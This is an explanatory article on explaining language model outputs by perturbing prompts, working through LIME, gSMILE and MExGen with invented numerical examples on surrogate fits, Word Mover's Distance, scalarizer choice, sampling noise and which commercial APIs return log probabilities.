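# Explaining Language Model Outputs by Perturbing the Prompt: Token Scores, Surrogate Models and Agreement with Human Judgment

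## What does it mean to explain an answer by the words of the prompt?

Input attribution explains a machine learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, for how much it influenced that output. For a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the input is a prompt (all the text the user supplies, including instructions and documents) and the output is a written answer. The scores usually appear as a heat map, a copy of the prompt with the influential words shaded.

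Many methods find the scores by removing, masking or replacing some words of the prompt, running the model again and measuring how much the answer changes. The idea, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) state it in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, is that altering an important part of the input will change the output significantly.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

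Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a large language model as a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In practice the units are tokens, which are sometimes words and sometimes fragments of words. In an example from Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" has five words but eight tokens, because "Krusty" splits into "Kr" and "usty", "Krab" splits into "Kr" and "ab", and the question mark is its own token. Given those tokens, the model assigned a probability of about 36% to "No" as the next token, more than to any other.

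A token can be a fragment of a word, such as "usty", and a score for a fragment is no use to most readers. So many methods called "token-level" actually score whole words, and some score phrases or sentences. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes open-source software that lets users treat a token, a word, a phrase or a full sentence as one unit.

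The model writes an answer by repeatedly computing the probabilities, picking a token and adding it to the text. *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, illustrates several rules for picking with the prompt "The city of Paris is". Greedy choice always takes the most likely token and continues the prompt with "the capital of France". Nucleus sampling draws at random from only the most likely tokens (here, those that together hold 90% of the probability) and gives "known for its stunning architecture". An unrestricted draw gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", which is surely an exaggeration.

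The same prompt can produce different texts, which makes attribution harder. If someone deletes a word from the prompt and the answer changes, the change may come partly from the missing word and partly from random sampling, and a single pair of answers cannot separate the two.

### The LIME recipe

A perturbed prompt is a copy of the prompt with some parts removed, masked or replaced. Its mask is a list that marks each part as unchanged (1) or changed (0). If the parts are words, dropping "the" from "Is this the Krusty Krab?" leaves "Is this Krusty Krab?", with the mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). One perturbed prompt with several words missing cannot show which of them affected the output, but a few hundred perturbed prompts together often can. A surrogate is a simple model, usually a weighted linear regression, fitted to these prompts to predict the change in the output from the mask alone. Its coefficients,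 one per word, serve as the attribution scores.

The procedure goes back to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes.

1. List the words of the text and treat each one as a switch, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The original text is a row of ones.
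2. Make a large number of altered copies by switching off words at random. The number of words that stay on is itself random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest, for example "positive review".
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original text $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
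5. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities. If $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for a copy and $z'$ is the copy's mask, the fit looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimise $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-w\cdot z')^2$.

To keep the result readable, LIME gives nonzero coefficients to only a fixed number of words. It first selects those words with Lasso (a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero) and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence raised the probability of the class, and a negative one means that it lowered it. The scores hold only near the text being explained, so a word that determines the prediction for one film review may have no effect on the prediction for another. For small classifiers, the method takes little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random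 forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies, in under three seconds on a laptop.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) keeps the masks, weights and linear surrogate, but step 3 does not work directly on a language model. The regression needs a number as its target, such as the class probability a classifier returns, so some rule must first turn each text the language model generates into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such a rule a scalarizer and describe two broad kinds. If the model's probabilities are available, the rule can measure how likely the original answer remains under the perturbed prompt by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens. If only text is available, the rule can measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

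The choice changes what a score means. A LIME coefficient shows which way a word pushed the prediction, for example towards "positive review". A score based on text similarity shows that the answer changed when the word was removed, but not how it changed. Each token of the answer can also be explained separately, as Mindful Modeler points out, but then a prompt of eight tokens and an answer of six already produce 48 scores.

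### When only an API is available

Outsiders can use many of the leading language models only through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns text. Dehghani and colleagues argue for black-box methods for this reason. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. LIME and its descendants are black-box methods because they only run the model on altered text. Gradient-based methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input's internal representation. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot run these methods on a closed model.

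Closed models differ in whether they return log probabilities. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude return none, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the top few tokens. A September 2025 copy of Anthropic's documentation supports this for one Claude interface, the one that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, where asking for log probabilities has no effect.

Scores based only on the output text are coarser than those based on log probabilities, but they are often the only ones an outsider can get. Suppose that deleting a word cuts the probability of "No" from 90% to 60%. Log probabilities show this drop, but with greedy decoding the model still answers "No", so a text-only score would suggest that the word had no effect.

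### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The scores can be judged by at least two standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many researchers conflate them.

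An explanation that looks right to people may not be faithful to the model. In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to label customer messages "urgent" or "routine". One message reads, "My card was stolen yesterday. Kind regards, Tom." The model correctly answers "urgent", but through some accident of its training the answer depends on the word "regards". The model still answers "urgent" if "stolen" is deleted, but changes its answer to "routine" if "regards" is deleted. A faithful explanation therefore gives "regards" the highest score, which will look like a bug in the explanation software to anyone at the bank. They would accept an explanation that highlights "stolen", even though it is false.

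Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, which have no newsgroup headers, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The explanation was valuable because it differed from what a sensible reader would have highlighted, so grading it by agreement with such a reader would have lowered its score.

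A poor match between scores and human labels can therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that the model relies on odd words, and we can't tell which from the match alone. A good match is not much better evidence of faithfulness, because someone could get a perfect match without running the model, by highlighting the words the annotators marked.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, since anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that use labels provided by people, because these bring in beliefs about what the model should do. They worry most about a judge who reads a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it. Because any explanation is an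 approximation, they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of passing or failing a method outright.

### Three meanings of "human-aligned"

Dehghani and colleagues report that gSMILE produces "reliable human-aligned attributions". This phrase can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Explaining an answer by the words of the prompt can mean giving the highest scores to the words people marked as important. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for checking this, in which annotators marked the passages that support the right answer. They call this kind of agreement "plausibility", but Jacovi and Goldberg use the same word to mean persuasiveness, so the term is best avoided. DeYoung and colleagues say explicitly that agreement does not establish whether the model relied on the marked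 words. In the bank's case, the explanation that shades "stolen" passes this test, while the faithful one fails. The annotators also do not fully agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from about 0.62 on a set of yes/no questions to 0.85 on a fact-checking task.

It can also mean that people find the explanations convincing. Researchers test this by showing people explanations and asking how well each seems to account for the output, which measures perceived faithfulness. These judgments can differ from automated measurements. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that people perceived some methods as more faithful than others that had looked similar in automated tests.

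It can also mean that the explanations help people predict what the model will do, which is called simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines simulatability as how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which concerns consistency with the model's decision process. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

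This test reverses the ranking of the bank's two explanations. An employee who had seen "stolen" shaded would wrongly expect Tom's message to stay "urgent" without its "Kind regards", while a colleague who had seen "regards" shaded would correctly expect the label to change. Hase and Bansal found a similar gap in practice, where people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

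Of the three, help with prediction is the closest to faithfulness, but the two still differ. Usefulness in a looser sense is further from faithfulness, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a heat map shades random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by relying on the answers that came with shaded content words, even though those words had nothing to do with the answers.

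People can also predict a model's outputs well without learning anything from the explanation, simply because they know the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with language models used in place of people. The language models had to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where half of those outputs were wrong, so always naming the correct class would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, they could score above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations, including LIME scores, slightly improved the predictions of three of the four language models and worsened those of the fourth.

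## How does fitting a simple model to altered prompts produce a score for each word?

gSMILE follows LIME's procedure with two changes. The surrogate predicts a distance between two answers instead of a class probability, and a second distance, this time between two prompts, determines how much weight each altered prompt gets. The weighting comes from SMILE, the method introduced in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* (2023). Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis that sets out gSMILE at greater length, describes SMILE as LIME with statistical distances in place of simpler ones such as cosine or Euclidean distance.

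### The altered prompts

gSMILE splits a prompt into words, not tokens, and makes copies that keep some words and drop others. Suppose an invented model answers "Paris" to the prompt "capital France please". Its three words allow eight masks, from 111 (all words kept) to 000 (none kept). Each extra word doubles the number. "What is the meaning of life?", the prompt behind several of Dehghani and colleagues' results, has 64 possible masks, and a thirty-word prompt has over a billion, so the method has to use a sample for prompts much longer than a short question. Their experiments used between 30 and 1,024 altered prompts for each original.

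The model then answers every altered prompt. For the $j$-th one, gSMILE records three things:

- the mask $z_j$
- the distance $\delta_j$ between the altered prompt and the original prompt
- the distance $\Delta_j$ between the new answer and the original answer

The regression predicts $\Delta_j$ from $z_j$, and $\delta_j$ affects only the weights.

### How far apart are two texts?

Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Each distribution can be thought of as a heap of earth, with the same total amount in both. The work of moving earth is the amount moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one heap into the other. This is more informative than a measure of overlap, which gives the same value for two heaps with no ground in common whether they are a metre or a mile apart. The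 Wasserstein distance is much larger when they are a mile apart.

Word Mover's Distance applies this to texts. It represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Each text gets one unit of earth, divided among its words in proportion to how often they occur. The distance is the cheapest way to move the earth from the words of one text to the words of the other:

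$$\text{WMD}=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}T_{kl}\,d(w_k,w_l),\qquad \sum_l T_{kl}=p_k,\quad \sum_k T_{kl}=q_l.$$

Here $T_{kl}$ is the amount of earth moved from word $k$ of the first text to word $l$ of the second, and $d(w_k,w_l)$ is the distance between their embeddings. Word $k$ starts with a share $p_k$ of the earth, and word $l$ must end with a share $q_l$. The two constraints ensure that all the earth leaves the first text and that each word of the second receives its share.

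In "capital France please", each word holds a third of the total weight. If "please" is removed, the other two words must hold half each, so a sixth moves from "please" to each of them. Suppose "please" is 1.2 from both other words, and "capital" and "France" are 0.6 apart. The earth mover's distance between the original prompt and the prompt without "please" is then $\tfrac16\cdot1.2+\tfrac16\cdot1.2=0.40$. Removing either "capital" or "France" instead gives a distance of $\tfrac16\cdot0.6+\tfrac16\cdot1.2=0.30$.

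gSMILE uses Word Mover's Distance for the answers as well as the prompts. Because the measure ignores word order, "Anna owes Ben" and "Ben owes Anna" are at distance zero, and a deletion that changed the first answer into the second would count as having no effect. Other scalarizers have different blind spots.

### The weights

gSMILE weights the altered prompts as LIME does, with Word Mover's Distance as the measure of closeness:

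$$w_j=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_j}{\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the copy without "capital" gets a weight of about 0.70 and the copy without "please" about 0.53. With $\sigma=0.2$, the weights are about 0.11 and 0.02, so the copy without "please" barely counts. The choice of $\sigma$ can matter a good deal, but Dehghani and colleagues give no value for it.

In this example, the copy without "please" has the lowest weight of the three single deletions, even though "please" barely affects the answer. This is because the weight depends on how far the missing word is in meaning from the rest of the prompt, and a polite word can be quite far from place names.

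Dehghani's formula computes the weights from the distances between prompts, as above, but two prose summaries in the thesis describe weights computed from the distances between outputs. Anyone who followed the summaries would give the least weight to the copies in which a deletion changed the answer most. The formula is surely the intended version, since it matches the paper and LIME.

### Three words, worked through

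The surrogate is a linear function of the mask, $h(z)=\theta_0+\theta\cdot z$, with one coefficient per word and an intercept $\theta_0$. gSMILE picks the values that minimise the weighted squared error over the $J$ altered prompts:

$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j\left(\Delta_j-\theta_0-\theta\cdot z_j\right)^2.$$

This is weighted least squares. A copy with weight 0.5 counts as half an observation, so an error in the surrogate's prediction of its $\Delta$ adds less to the loss than an equal error for a copy close to the original.

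The table gives invented distances for all eight versions of the prompt, with the predictions of a surrogate fitted with equal weights. (Equal weights also avoid a small problem with the empty prompt, which has no words to receive any earth and so has no Word Mover's Distance from the original.)

| Prompt | Mask | Measured $\Delta$ | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital France please | 111 | 0 | 0.05 |
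| capital France | 110 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| capital please | 101 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| France please | 011 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| capital | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| France | 010 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| please | 001 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| (empty) | 000 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

With every mask present once and all weights equal, each coefficient is simply the average $\Delta$ of the four prompts that contain the word minus the average of the four that lack it. For "capital":

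$$\frac{0+0.05+0.60+0.65}{4}-\frac{0.40+0.45+0.80+0.85}{4}=0.325-0.625=-0.30.$$

The same calculation gives $0.225-0.725=-0.50$ for "France" and $0.45-0.50=-0.05$ for "please". The intercept, 0.90, is the surrogate's prediction for the empty prompt. Every prediction is 0.05 too high or too low, so the squared errors add up to 0.02. The squared deviations of the measured distances from their mean of 0.475 add up to 0.705. The surrogate fit is therefore $R^2=1-0.02/0.705\approx0.97$.

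Leave-one-out is a simpler method that removes each word alone from the full prompt and measures the change. It gives 0.40 for "capital", 0.60 for "France" and 0.05 for "please". This ranking matches the surrogate's, but the scores for "capital" and "France" are each 0.10 larger in absolute value.

The two methods give different scores because the effect of removing "capital" or "France" depends on whether the other word is present. When "France" is in the prompt, removing "capital" raises the distance by 0.40. When "France" is already gone, the answer is already far from "Paris", and removing "capital" adds only 0.20. The leave-one-out score for "capital" is therefore 0.40. The surrogate has a single coefficient for "capital", which is the average of the two effects, 0.30. For "France", the effects are 0.60 and 0.40, and the coefficient is 0.50. "Please" adds 0.05 whatever else is present,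 so both methods give it the same score.

Both sets of scores are valid: leave-one-out measures what a word contributes to the complete prompt, while an equal-weight regression measures its average contribution across the complete prompt and copies with words missing. The faster the weights fall as more words go missing, the closer the regression comes to leave-one-out. If each missing word cuts a copy's weight to a quarter (so 1/4 for one missing word, 1/16 for two and 1/64 for all three), the coefficients become −0.36, −0.56 and −0.05. So two people could run gSMILE on the same prompt, with the same answers, and publish different scores because they chose different values of $\sigma$.

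One passage of the thesis describes making the altered prompts by changing one word at a time. If the data held only those copies and the original, the surrogate would have as many coefficients as observations and would fit perfectly. Its coefficients would be the leave-one-out scores with their signs reversed, so the regression would add no information. The paper instead describes selectively including or excluding words, and producing 64 different masks for a six-word prompt would require removing several words at once.

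### Reading the signs and the colours

All three coefficients are negative because the surrogate predicts distance from the original answer, and keeping an influential word in the prompt reduces that distance. The more a word matters, the more negative its coefficient. In LIME, a negative coefficient instead means that the word is evidence against the class being explained.

gSMILE's last step colours the words of the prompt by their coefficients, and in Dehghani and colleagues' heat maps a darker red means more influence. To get there from negative coefficients, the software has to reverse the sign or discard it. Usually the choice makes no difference, but a coefficient can be positive. Suppose the prompt ends with "Reply in English, not French." In copies that have lost "English" and "not", the stray "French" may produce an answer in French, a long way from the original, and removing "French"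 as well brings the answer back to English. Given enough copies like these, "French" gets a positive coefficient. A heat map that discards signs would shade it as an important word. One that reverses them would rank it below a word with no effect at all.

The scores also don't show how a word changed the answer. If deleting one word turns "Paris" into "Lyon" and deleting another turns it into a paragraph about the history of Paris, the two words can get the same score. To find out how a dark red word affected the answer, the user has to read the answers to the prompts that lack it.

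### Distributions in theory, single texts in practice

The theory behind gSMILE compares probability distributions. In Dehghani and colleagues' notation, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the output change for an altered prompt $\hat x_j$ is

$$\Delta(x,\hat x_j)=W\big(\pi(y\mid x),\,\pi(y\mid\hat x_j)\big),$$

the Wasserstein distance between everything the model might answer to the original and everything it might answer to the copy. An outsider with an API cannot compute this. In the practical part of the paper, the model generates a text from each prompt, and gSMILE compares the texts.

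The formula for that comparison is hard to interpret. It takes a list of $n$ numbers from each text, $e$ for the original answer and $e'$ for the new one, and computes

$$\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i-e'_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

This equals the Wasserstein distance between two lists of numbers if both lists are sorted first, but the formula doesn't include sorting. Dehghani and colleagues also describe Word Mover's Distance as the model that extracts the numbers, but it returns a single distance for a pair of texts. The most natural reading is that $\Delta$ is the Word Mover's Distance between the two generated texts, which also fits the rest of the paper.

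The gap between theory and practice disappears when the model picks its words by greedy decoding. The model then always gives the same answer to the same prompt (at least in principle), so each distribution puts all its probability on one text, and the distance between two distributions is the distance between their texts.

With random sampling, the measured $\Delta$ and the theoretical $\Delta$ differ. Suppose the model answers the original prompt with "Paris" half the time and with "The capital is Paris" the other half, and that these texts lie 0.4 apart. If the prompt is left unchanged, the two distributions are identical, so the theoretical $\Delta$ is zero. But two single answers will differ half the time, so the measured $\Delta$ averages 0.20, four times the effect of "please" in the worked example. Single samples overstate the change in other cases too, because drawing one answer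 from each distribution amounts to moving the earth by a random plan, and on average a random plan cannot move it a shorter distance than the best plan.

Generating several answers to each prompt and computing the distance between the two sets of answers would follow the theory more closely, but it would also multiply the number of calls to the model. Dehghani and colleagues already list the method's need for up to 1,024 calls per prompt as a limitation.

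### The test that discards small changes

gSMILE includes a significance test meant to separate real changes from chance. Before fitting the surrogate, it runs a bootstrap, a procedure that estimates how large a difference could arise by chance by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand. The test starts with two lists of numbers, one for the original answer and one for the new answer, and measures the Wasserstein distance between them. It then pools the lists, draws two random lists of the original sizes from the pool and measures the distance between those. After 100,000 repetitions, the share of random pairs that lie further apart than the real pair is the p-value. A high p-value means that a random split often produces a difference as large as the real one, and gSMILE discards that altered prompt.

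This does not deal with the sampling problem, which is that the model might have given an equally different answer if someone had run the original prompt again. According to the thesis, the two lists hold the embeddings of the original answer and the new one, so the test only shows whether the contents of those two texts differ by more than a random shuffle would produce. Checking whether a rerun would differ as much requires repeated answers to the same prompt, which the test does not use.

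When answers are very short, the way ties are counted can decide the result. The paper counts only random pairs that are further apart than the real pair, while the thesis also counts ties. Suppose each list holds one embedding per word, and the answers are "Paris" and "Lyon". A random pair is then either the same word twice, at distance zero, or both words, at the same distance as the real pair. Under the paper's rule the p-value is 0, so the change counts as significant. Under the thesis's rule it is about 0.5, and gSMILE would discard the change.

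Discarding small changes before this regression is also strange, because a prompt whose answer stayed the same is good evidence that the missing words did not matter. In the worked example, suppose the test removes the two rows with the smallest distances, 111 and 110. Refitting the surrogate to the other six gives −0.20 for "capital", −0.40 for "France" and −0.05 for "please", with an intercept of 0.85. The scores for the two important words are each 0.10 closer to zero than before, because only the discarded rows contained both words. The new surrogate fits the remaining rows perfectly, with $R^2=1$, but it predicts a distance of 0.20 for the full prompt, where the true distance is zero by definition. It therefore describes the user's original prompt less accurately, despite its higher $R^2$.

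### Does a small edit cause a small change?

Dehghani and colleagues justify the linear surrogate by assuming that the language model is Lipschitz continuous. A function has this property if there is a constant $L$ such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. From this they infer that the output change $f$ is close to linear near the original prompt:

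$$f(x')\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x).$$

The inference fails at the original prompt, which is where it is needed. A Lipschitz function can have corners. For example, $|x|$ is Lipschitz with $L=1$ but has no slope at zero. The distance from the original answer also has a minimum of zero, at the original prompt, because it cannot be negative. If the distance is smooth at that minimum, its slope is zero in every direction and the formula gives every word a score of zero. If it has a corner there, the formula does not apply.

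The assumption is also weak unless $L$ is small. Any finite set of distinct prompts and answers satisfies it if $L$ is the largest ratio of answer change to prompt change in the set. In the worked example, dropping "France" moves the prompt by 0.30 and the answer by 0.60, a ratio of 2. Dropping "please" moves the prompt further, by 0.40, but the answer by only 0.05, a ratio of 0.125. Even in this example, which was invented to be easy, the distance between prompts is a poor guide to the distance between answers.

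Their argument also bounds the Wasserstein distance by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible answer. It is correct that the Wasserstein distance is small if the probabilities barely change, but this does not show that a small edit barely changes the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, changing even one word of the answer raises the total variation distance from 0 to its maximum of 1.

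The gSMILE paper lists among its limitations that altering single tokens can change the output disproportionately, even when the meaning of the prompt is largely intact, and that this "challenges the assumption of local smoothness". Its introduction gives an example from work on OPRO, a Google Research method for finding better prompts. A model scored 80.2% on a set of school mathematics problems when told to take a deep breath and work step by step, compared with 71.8% for the plainer step-by-step instruction. In the paper's stability test, adding a token to the end of a prompt was often enough to change which words gSMILE identified as important.

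The regression can still be useful, because it does not really need smoothness. Its inputs are masks of ones and zeros, so it can fit a sudden jump in the answer if the jump happens whenever a particular word is missing. In the worked example, dropping "France" caused a large jump, and the fit was still 0.97. The regression does need the effects of missing words to roughly add up. If dropping "the" transforms the answer in one copy of the prompt and does nothing in another, the surrogate averages the two effects and $R^2$ falls. The Lipschitz argument cannot show in advance whether the effects will add up for a given prompt, so users of gSMILE have to check the fit each time.

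## What should count as a change in the answer?

A surrogate predicts one number for each altered prompt, so what the scores explain depends on what that number measures. gSMILE uses the Word Mover's Distance between two answers. With the same model and prompt, a different measure can rank the words differently without either ranking being wrong.

Suppose a prompt contains a medicine leaflet and asks whether children can take the tablets. The model answers, "The tablets are safe for children." Deleting one word of the leaflet changes the answer to, "The tablets are not safe for children." Anyone using the explanation would want that word to get a high score.

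### Scoring the original answer

If the model's probabilities are available, there is no need to generate a second answer at all. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose method is called MExGen, measure how likely the original answer remains under the altered prompt $x$:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

The original answer has $\ell$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The software gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original answer and records the probability of each answer token. For an answer of one token, such as a class label, the formula gives the log probability of that label.

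Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the logarithms, instead of adding them up or multiplying the probabilities, for two reasons. The average corrects for the length of the answer, and log probabilities tend to be closer to a linear function of the input, which suits a linear surrogate. (Within a single prompt the length correction changes nothing, because the original answer has the same length in every row of the regression.)

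In the leaflet example, we treat each word of the answer as one token. If the deletion changes only the prediction after "The tablets are", where the probability of "safe" falls from 0.90 to 0.05 because "not" is now more likely, the score falls by $(\ln 0.90-\ln 0.05)/6\approx0.48$.

Now suppose that deleting another word leaves the model just as likely to answer that the tablets are safe, but more likely to start with "Children can take". The probability of "The" as the first token falls from 0.90 to 0.05, and the score falls by the same 0.48. This scalarizer measures whether the model would still write these exact words, so the score can fall as much for a rephrasing as for a reversal of the answer.

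### Comparing two texts

Without probabilities, the model has to answer every altered prompt, and the scalarizer compares each new answer with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues test several ways of doing this:

- **Embedding similarity** represents each answer by a single list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
- **BERTScore** gives every token an embedding that depends on its context, pairs up similar tokens from the two answers and scores the overall match.
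- **BARTScore** uses the formula above, but with a separate language model that receives the new answer as its input. It measures how likely that model would be to write the original answer after reading the new one.
- **Entailment** uses a model of natural language inference, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

Similarity measures can miss a "not" that reverses the answer. Under gSMILE's Word Mover's Distance, each of the six words in the original answer has a weight of $\tfrac16$, and each of the seven words in the reversed answer has a weight of $\tfrac17$. Turning the original into the reversed answer therefore moves a weight of $\tfrac16-\tfrac17=\tfrac1{42}$ from each of the six shared words to "not". If "not" is at distance 1 from all of them, the total distance is $6\cdot\tfrac1{42}\approx0.14$.

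In the harmless paraphrase "Children can take the tablets safely," three words are unchanged and add nothing to the distance. Suppose "safe" is 0.3 from "safely", and every other pairing of the remaining words is 0.9 apart. The distance is then $(0.3+0.9+0.9)/6=0.35$, so the paraphrase counts as more than twice as large a change as the reversal. The problem is worse for longer answers. In an answer of $n$ different words, inserting one "not" at distance 1 adds only $1/(n+1)$ to the total, which is about 0.01 for a hundred words.

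Embedding similarity and BERTScore can have the same problem, since the two answers share a topic and almost all their words. BERTScore's embeddings depend on context, so the "not" can also change the embeddings of nearby words, but how much depends on the embedding model.

Entailment handles this pair well, because "safe" does not imply "not safe". But the basic version checks only whether the new answer follows from the original. A new answer of "The tablets are safe for children over two" does follow, so the measure may register almost no change even though the answer now has an age limit. Checking entailment in both directions fixes this, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did so in their experiments.

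### How much does the choice matter?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same outputs with each scalarizer and compared the resulting rankings. The outputs were DistilBart's summaries of 100 news articles and Flan-T5-Large's answers to 200 reading-comprehension questions. Both models are very small by current standards, at 306 million and 770 million parameters.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between BERTScore and SUMM, a close relative of BARTScore, was 0.75 for the summaries and 0.83 for the questions. Embedding similarity mostly agreed with BERTScore. Log probability gave rankings unlike those from any of the text-only measures. They conclude that different tasks may need different scalarizers, but the two settings also used different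 models and attribution algorithms, so the task may not be the cause of the difference.

SUMM comes from the code of SHAP, a widely used explanation library, which uses it in place of the model's own log-odds when an API returns only text. Its scores were less similar to those from log probability for the summaries (cosine similarity of about 0.61) than for the questions (about 0.78). For the summaries, SUMM's auxiliary model was DistilBart, the model under study, an advantage that nobody explaining a closed model would have.

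They also removed the highest-scored parts of the input and measured the change in the output with BERTScore, log probability and BARTScore in turn. For the summaries, when the test used log probability or BARTScore, the explanation built with the same measure usually did best. A scalarizer can therefore look good simply because the evaluator also chose it for the test. Explanations built with log probability did well under all three measures, which is the best evidence in the comparison for using it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability whenever it is available.

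When log probability was unavailable, no measure was clearly best in the MExGen experiments. BERTScore came closest to log probability for the summaries and tied with SUMM for the questions. In the user study, people preferred the BERTScore explanations to the log-probability ones. *ICX360* (2025), the open-source toolkit that now includes MExGen, supports both log probability and measures that work without it.

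### New answers bring noise

A second advantage of scoring a fixed answer is that random sampling doesn't affect the comparison, because the answer is the same text in every row, whereas with a text-only scalarizer sampling affects every row.

A simple case shows how sampling affects the scores. Suppose sampling alone gives every measured distance a standard deviation of $s$, independently for each prompt, and each word is missing from half of the $J$ altered prompts in a balanced pattern. With equal weights, each word's coefficient is the difference between two averages of $J/2$ distances, so its standard deviation is $2s/\sqrt J$.

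The earlier model picks at random between a short and a longer way of saying "Paris", which are 0.4 apart. For an unchanged prompt, the measured distance is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, so $s=0.20$. With eight altered prompts, the standard deviation of a coefficient is about 0.14, nearly three times the true effect of "please" (0.05). With 64 altered prompts, the standard deviation equals the effect. Reducing it to a fifth of the effect takes 1,600 calls to the model, more than Dehghani and colleagues made for any prompt.

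Every distance is measured from the original answer, which is one random sample from the model. If that sample happens to be the longer phrasing, every row measures distance from the longer phrasing, however many altered prompts are used. Keeping the original answer fixed is appropriate for explaining why the model gave that particular answer, but studying how the model usually responds requires several original answers.

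The noise also undermines guarantees that hold for deterministic models. *llmSHAP* (2025) scores the parts of a prompt using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It warns that some of the defining properties of Shapley values can fail if the model draws a new answer each time. Its software can store the result for each combination of parts and reuse it, which keeps the calculations consistent, but an unrepresentative first answer is then reused too.

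### What the commercial APIs return

The obvious remedy is to use log probabilities or switch off sampling, but outsiders can do neither with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model, released on 3 September, does not support log probabilities or custom values of temperature and top-p, the two settings that control how random the sampling is. The entries for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September, do not mention log probabilities.

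Some earlier OpenAI models do return log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users got them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, at least with reasoning turned off. When users also requested several alternative tokens at each position, they often got a server error. For the original GPT-5 models, the thread quotes an error message stating that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

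The evidence is older for models from companies other than OpenAI. The documentation on Claude is from 2025. For Gemini, one report conflicts with Mindful Modeler's list. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user gets an error when requesting log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

An API that returns log probabilities may still not return the ones that MExGen's formula needs. The formula uses the probabilities of the tokens in the original answer, which the model may no longer write once the prompt has changed. The forum users received probabilities only for the tokens that the model had just written. In the leaflet example, the API would report the probability of "not" after "The tablets are". It would report the probability of "safe" only if "safe" made the list of alternatives, and the probabilities after that would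 belong to a different sentence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to the whole vocabulary because an altered prompt can make an original token so unlikely that it drops off a short list.

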